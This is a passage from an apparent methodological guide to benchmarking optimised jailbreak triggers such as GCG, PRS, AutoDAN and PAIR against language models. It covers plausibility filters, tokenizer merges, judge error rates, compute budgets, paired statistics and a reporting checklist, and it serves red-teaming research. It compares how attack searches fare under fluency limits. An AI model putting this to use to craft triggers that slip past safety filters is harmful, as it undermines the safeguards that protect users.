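$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

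A prompt passes if every window scores below 38,276, which means a typical token has at least about a 1 in 38,000 chance of following the token before it. This threshold was chosen so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass.

The table shows average success rates on ten models.

| Method | No limit | Filter applied after the search | Limit built into the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
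| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the ten results. The paper prints 9%, which those results don't support.

Any constraint on the final input should apply during the search. Filtering only the finished triggers makes BEAST and PAIR, which write fairly fluent text, look much better than GCG, but GCG is ahead of both again once the search itself rejects candidates that break the constraint.

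The limit has its own biases. It rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones. A text that passes can also be unreadable, since a string of common word pairs can still be nonsense. The limit's main advantage over one based on a language model's perplexity is that it needs less computing. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to each kind of limit on Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 62% of requests either way, but needed about 4.5 times as much computing with the model's own perplexity. With a fixed computing budget, using the model's perplexity could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

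### Triggers that change when someone types them

A trigger can fail when someone types it because the tokenizer merges part of it with the surrounding text. Suppose the trigger ends with the token "sea" and the fixed text after it begins with "shell". The tokenizer may turn the typed text into the single token "seashell", which the search never tested.

The usual check in GCG implementations covers only the trigger and misses such merges, so *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, this wider check caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing tools, and the problem affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible to type. Together with fixes for misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, the wider check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

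The fair procedure is to run the full check during the search, save the final trigger as text and test that text in a fresh conversation. Scoring triggers as tokens gives GCG an advantage over an investigator, whose prompts are text from the start. But if the check is faulty, scoring the triggers as text penalises GCG for a bug.

Target strings need a similar check. *Claudini* excludes random strings whose tokens change when converted to text and back. Otherwise, a model could repeat the right characters using different tokens, and a token-by-token comparison would count this as a failure.

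### What counts as success

Suppose the target is "Seven lanterns voted for marmalade" and each word is one token. After trigger A, the model gives each target word a probability of 60%. After trigger B, it gives each of the first four words 99%, then gives "marmalade" 45% and "jam" 50%.

| Test | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy exact match | success | failure |
| Frequency in random samples | 8% | 43% |
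| Log-probability | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Judge reading the greedy output | success | depends on whether "jam" is close enough |

Greedy exact match is the strictest test, but it discards near misses, and small numerical differences can change its result. *AdversariaLLM* reports that when common software batched prompts of different lengths, Llama-3.1-8B's 256-token greedy output matched its single-prompt output only 19% of the time. Corrected code raised this to 71%. All final triggers should therefore go through the same code, preferably one at a time.

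Sampled frequency is closest to what users would experience. It depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and measuring a low frequency takes many samples.

The log-probability of a target string can be computed exactly, and it can distinguish between two triggers that both fail to elicit the behaviour. If two models use different tokenizers, only the total for the string is comparable, because the average per token depends on how many tokens each model splits the string into. A high value doesn't show that the model will go on to behave as intended. Boreiko and colleagues found that Gemma-7B quickly came to assign a high probability to the target opening but often refused immediately after it.

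A judge is the only option when the behaviour has no fixed wording, but its mistakes then become part of the result.

### Twenty-five tries and a fallible judge

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A method that succeeds 10% of the time on every target reaches 93% with 25 tries. A method that succeeds 20% of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest also averages 10% with one try, but it reaches only 50% with 25. So a study should report success with one try as well as with many.

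The extra tries don't have to be wasted on a single number. If $c$ of $n$ tries on a target succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in 25 tries, the estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is 37%. The same data can be used to estimate this chance for any number of tries up to 25, and these estimates can be plotted as a curve.

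False positives add up in the same way. To measure judges' errors, two of Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The judge used in their main experiments wrongly accepted 4% of failures and wrongly rejected 18% of successes. If a method never works and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 25 tries is

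$$1 - 0.96^{25} \approx 64\%$$

The judge's errors on answers to the same request probably aren't independent, so the real inflation should be smaller. The inflation also helps weak methods most, because they produce more failures that the judge can accept by mistake. A person or a different judge should check the response that counted as the success.

The instructions to a judge matter as well. If $r$ is the true success rate, $f_p$ the share of failures that the judge accepts and $f_n$ the share of successes that it rejects, the measured rate is

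$$m = r(1-f_n) + (1-r)f_p$$

Boreiko and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B as a judge with two sets of instructions. One gave a false positive rate of $f_p = 3\%$ and a false negative rate of $f_n = 42\%$, and the other gave 10% and 6%. A method with a true success rate of 50% would score 31% with the first and 52% with the second, so results from different judges are not comparable.

### The cost of one search

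With $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass and $4N$ for a backward pass, a model with 8 billion weights and 100 tokens of input and output needs

$$2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 100 = 1.6\times10^{12} \text{ FLOPs}$$

for a forward pass and twice that for a backward pass. A GCG step runs 512 candidates forward, plus one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. Over 500 steps, the total is

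$$500 \times \left(512 \times 1.6\times10^{12} + 4.8\times10^{12}\right) \approx 4.1\times10^{17}$$

Under the limit of $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs that Ben-Tov and Sharif used, this search would stop after about 364 steps.

The result is proportional to the number of tokens, so a long system prompt can multiply it. Software can avoid much of this computation by storing and reusing the calculations for the fixed text before the trigger. If 60 of the 100 tokens come before the trigger, the result falls to about $1.6\times10^{17}$. Papers should report whether their counts assume this saving, because two methods are not on the same budget if only one of them uses it.

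The FLOP count must also include any helper models and judges that the search uses. Boreiko and colleagues include them, but note that a look-up table of ready-made triggers would still count as zero FLOPs. The count also leaves out some of the work behind methods that start from prepared templates or triggers.

### When to count queries or time

Queries are a better unit than FLOPs for a commercial model that returns only text, because the experimenter usually doesn't know the model's size and so can't calculate FLOPs. The provider may also charge for each request or limit the number of requests. Each candidate should count as one query, since counting a batch as one would understate the number of queries in a GCG step by a factor of 512.

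Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline. It also reflects how well a method can use parallel hardware. GCG can test its 512 candidates at once, whereas the steps of soft prompt tuning must run one after another. But time also depends on the machine and the quality of the code. BEAST normally stops after a minute, so it gets more search on a faster chip. Boreiko and colleagues removed the time limit for this reason.

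*AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and FLOPs, and counts the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample responses to it. The separation matters because the total for the first example doesn't show how much compute each further example takes. Suppose plain sampling needs 10,000 responses to show a behaviour once, with each prompt and response totalling 300 tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter model this takes $4.8\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, about an eighth of the GCG search. Getting 20 examples by sampling takes about $10^{18}$ FLOPs, whereas a reliable GCG trigger, once found, produces the other 19 with almost no extra compute.

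The toolbox also tests the current trigger at every step by default, which shows how quickly a search succeeds. But if success at any step counts, a 500-step search gets 500 tries, so a fair comparison gives the other methods 500 tries too.

Another approach is to run each method at its own preferred budget and report the compute it used alongside the result. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into working code, kept each paper's settings and plotted success against the average number of tokens per request. Two methods, PAIR and GTA, had high success rates but used far more tokens than some others with competitive results. This approach avoids handicapping a method with an unsuitable budget. But a single point per method doesn't show how the methods that use many tokens would do with fewer, or how those that use few would do with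 more, so it would be more informative to plot a curve over several budgets. Tokens are also a poor measure of compute when the models differ in size, and the study did not include attacks that need gradients.

### When training an investigator pays off

An investigator becomes cheaper than separate searches once the number of targets exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{search}} - C_{\text{use}}}$$

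Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter investigator on a million pairs, each with a 64-token opening and a continuation. If the continuation is also about 64 tokens long, and training updates all the weights in one pass through the data, the supervised stage costs

$$6 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 128 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.1\times10^{18} \text{ FLOPs}$$

or about 20 searches at $3\times10^{17}$. Creating the pairs also costs something, because the target model has to write a million continuations.

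Preference training then used 25,000 target strings, with five prompts and five comparisons per string. Writing and scoring the five prompts takes about 10 forward passes. The comparisons involve 10 prompts, each needing the equivalent of three forward passes for training and one for the frozen reference model. That makes 50 passes per string, or $2.6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs per round across all the strings. Later rounds also score every prompt with the earlier investigators.

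| Stage | FLOPs | Equivalent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the million pairs | $2.0\times10^{18}$ | 7 |
| Supervised training | $6.1\times10^{18}$ | 20 |
| First preference round | $2.6\times10^{18}$ | 9 |
| Three more rounds | $9.2\times10^{18}$ | 31 |
| Total | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | 67 |

Writing and testing 25 prompts for a new target takes a negligible amount of compute, about $10^{14}$ FLOPs. Spread over the 4,096 web texts in Li and colleagues' test, the training compute per target is less than 2% of that for one search. But for a single suspicious sentence, GCG takes far less compute.

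These rough estimates assume that both methods succeed equally often. If they don't, compute per success is a better measure. The table leaves out the compute Li and colleagues used to try several learning rates, but they also reused the supervised investigator from the exact-string task for written criteria, which spreads its training compute over more uses. A new target model would probably need new training, while GCG can run on it immediately.

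Best-of-25 comparisons are also complicated because one more GCG run takes about as much compute as 70,000 more prompts from a trained investigator. Giving each method the same number of tries is therefore very different from giving each the same amount of compute, and a study should report results for both.

### Tuning, code and random seeds

Tuning a method also uses compute. A hundred trial searches of $10^{17}$ FLOPs each use $10^{19}$ FLOPs in total, more than the investigator's supervised training. Every method, including GCG, should get the same number of trials on the development targets, and the report should include the compute those trials used. More trials don't always help. In *Claudini*, tuning kept lowering the loss on the training targets after the loss on new targets had stopped improving.

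A badly reimplemented baseline can skew a comparison as much as an untuned one. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared code that their agents wrote from each attack's paper alone with code written with access to the official version. Access to the official code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, mainly by supplying defaults and details that the papers left out. For one complicated attack, the gain was almost 49 percentage points, which can easily exceed a new method's advantage over a baseline.

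Copying a baseline's result from its paper isn't safe. Fang and colleagues tried to match the original settings for all 30 attacks, but their results differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, with differences ranging from 16 points below to 20 above.

Each method also needs the same number of random seeds, which set the starting trigger and the random choices during the search. The experimenter should choose the seeds in advance and report every run. Comparing the best of five seeds for a new method with the average of five for GCG favours the new method, because the best result comes from five tries while the average estimates the result of a single try.

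### Four cheap controls

- **Random triggers.** These should have the same length, allowed tokens and number of final tries as the optimised ones. Their success rate shows how much comes from merely disturbing the prompt or from the judge's mistakes.
- **An instruction to repeat the target.** If it fits the rules and works, any method can succeed by copying. If the rules forbid copying, running it checks that they do so in practice.
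- **Plain sampling.** A budget of $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs buys about 190,000 responses from the 8-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens each, prompt included. If this already finds the behaviour, a complicated search adds little.
- **An ordinary written prompt.** Someone simply asks for the behaviour in a few different ways, without any optimisation.

The last control should include any template a method puts around its trigger. In tests on Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the handwritten template from Adaptive Attacks raised the average score of every trigger above 60% on new requests. Most of the effect came from the template, not the optimised tokens. PRS uses the same kind of template, so its large lead in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence that random search is better than GCG.

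### Paired tests and zero successes

Some targets are hard for every method, so the comparison should use the same targets for each method and compare results target by target. If method A succeeds on 60 of 100 targets and method B on 50, treating the results as separate samples gives a $p$-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a difference.

Suppose that both methods succeed on 45 targets, only A on 15, only B on 5 and neither on 35. McNemar's test uses only the 20 targets where the results differ, because the other 80 don't show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If each method's total stayed the same but the split were 30 to 20, the figure would be about 20%. Papers should therefore publish results for every target,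 since the totals alone aren't enough to run the test.

A hundred targets is also fairly few. If the true rates were 15% and 5%, as in this example, an experiment would need about 155 targets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Repeated seeds don't replace new targets, because three runs on one target tend to succeed or fail together. The analysis should therefore average the runs on each target before comparing methods. To compare losses, it can take the difference between the methods on each target, then resample the targets to estimate the uncertainty.

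When a method fails on all $n$ targets, the upper limit on its success rate $p$ is about $3/n$. This is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have a 5% chance, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. With no successes on 20 independent targets, the success rate could still be as high as 14%. Running five seeds on each target doesn't raise $n$ to 100 if the conclusion is about new targets. The limit applies only to that method at that budget, and a stronger search could still succeed on all 20. The same formula applies to plain sampling, where 190,000 responses without the behaviour put the upper limit on its frequency at about one in 63,000 for the prompts tested.

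### Reporting soft prompts beside text

Soft prompts should have their own table because they would usually come first in a shared ranking with discrete attacks. *AdversariaLLM* already lists attacks on embeddings as a separate type.

Giving both methods the same compute doesn't remove this advantage. For the model in the cost example, 500 steps of soft prompt tuning take $2.4\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, about 170 times fewer than GCG. With as many FLOPs as GCG, soft prompt tuning could run for about 86,000 steps. It makes more sense to report how the loss falls with the number of steps and vectors, and to include controls for behaviour that the vectors may have installed.

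Text produced by converting a soft prompt to tokens belongs in the main ranking, under the same rules as any other trigger. The compute reported for it should include the soft prompt search. Reporting results before and after conversion shows the projection gap.

### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The main measure, chosen before the test runs |
| Targets | Source, number, length, probability after an ordinary prompt, overlap with training data |
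| Model | Exact version, number format, system prompt, chat template |
| Access | Gradients, probabilities or text only, for each method |
| Trigger | Maximum length, position, banned tokens, rules on copying |
| Plausibility | Any limit, and whether it applied during the search |
| Text check | Success after typing the trigger into a fresh conversation |
| Success test | Decoding method, temperature, exact rule or full instructions to the judge |
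| Judge errors | False positives and false negatives on hand-labelled responses from each method |
| Tries | Success with one try and with $k$ tries, using the same $k$ for all methods |
| Search cost | FLOPs, queries and time, with helper models included and sampling counted separately |
| Training cost | Data creation, all training stages and the break-even number of targets |
| Tuning | Trials per method, development targets, source of the baseline code |
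| Seeds | Number, starting triggers and results of every run |
| Controls | Random triggers, repeat instruction, plain sampling, written prompt or bare template |
| Statistics | Results per target, paired test, upper bound after zero successes |
| Soft prompts | Separate table with number of vectors, steps and results before and after conversion |
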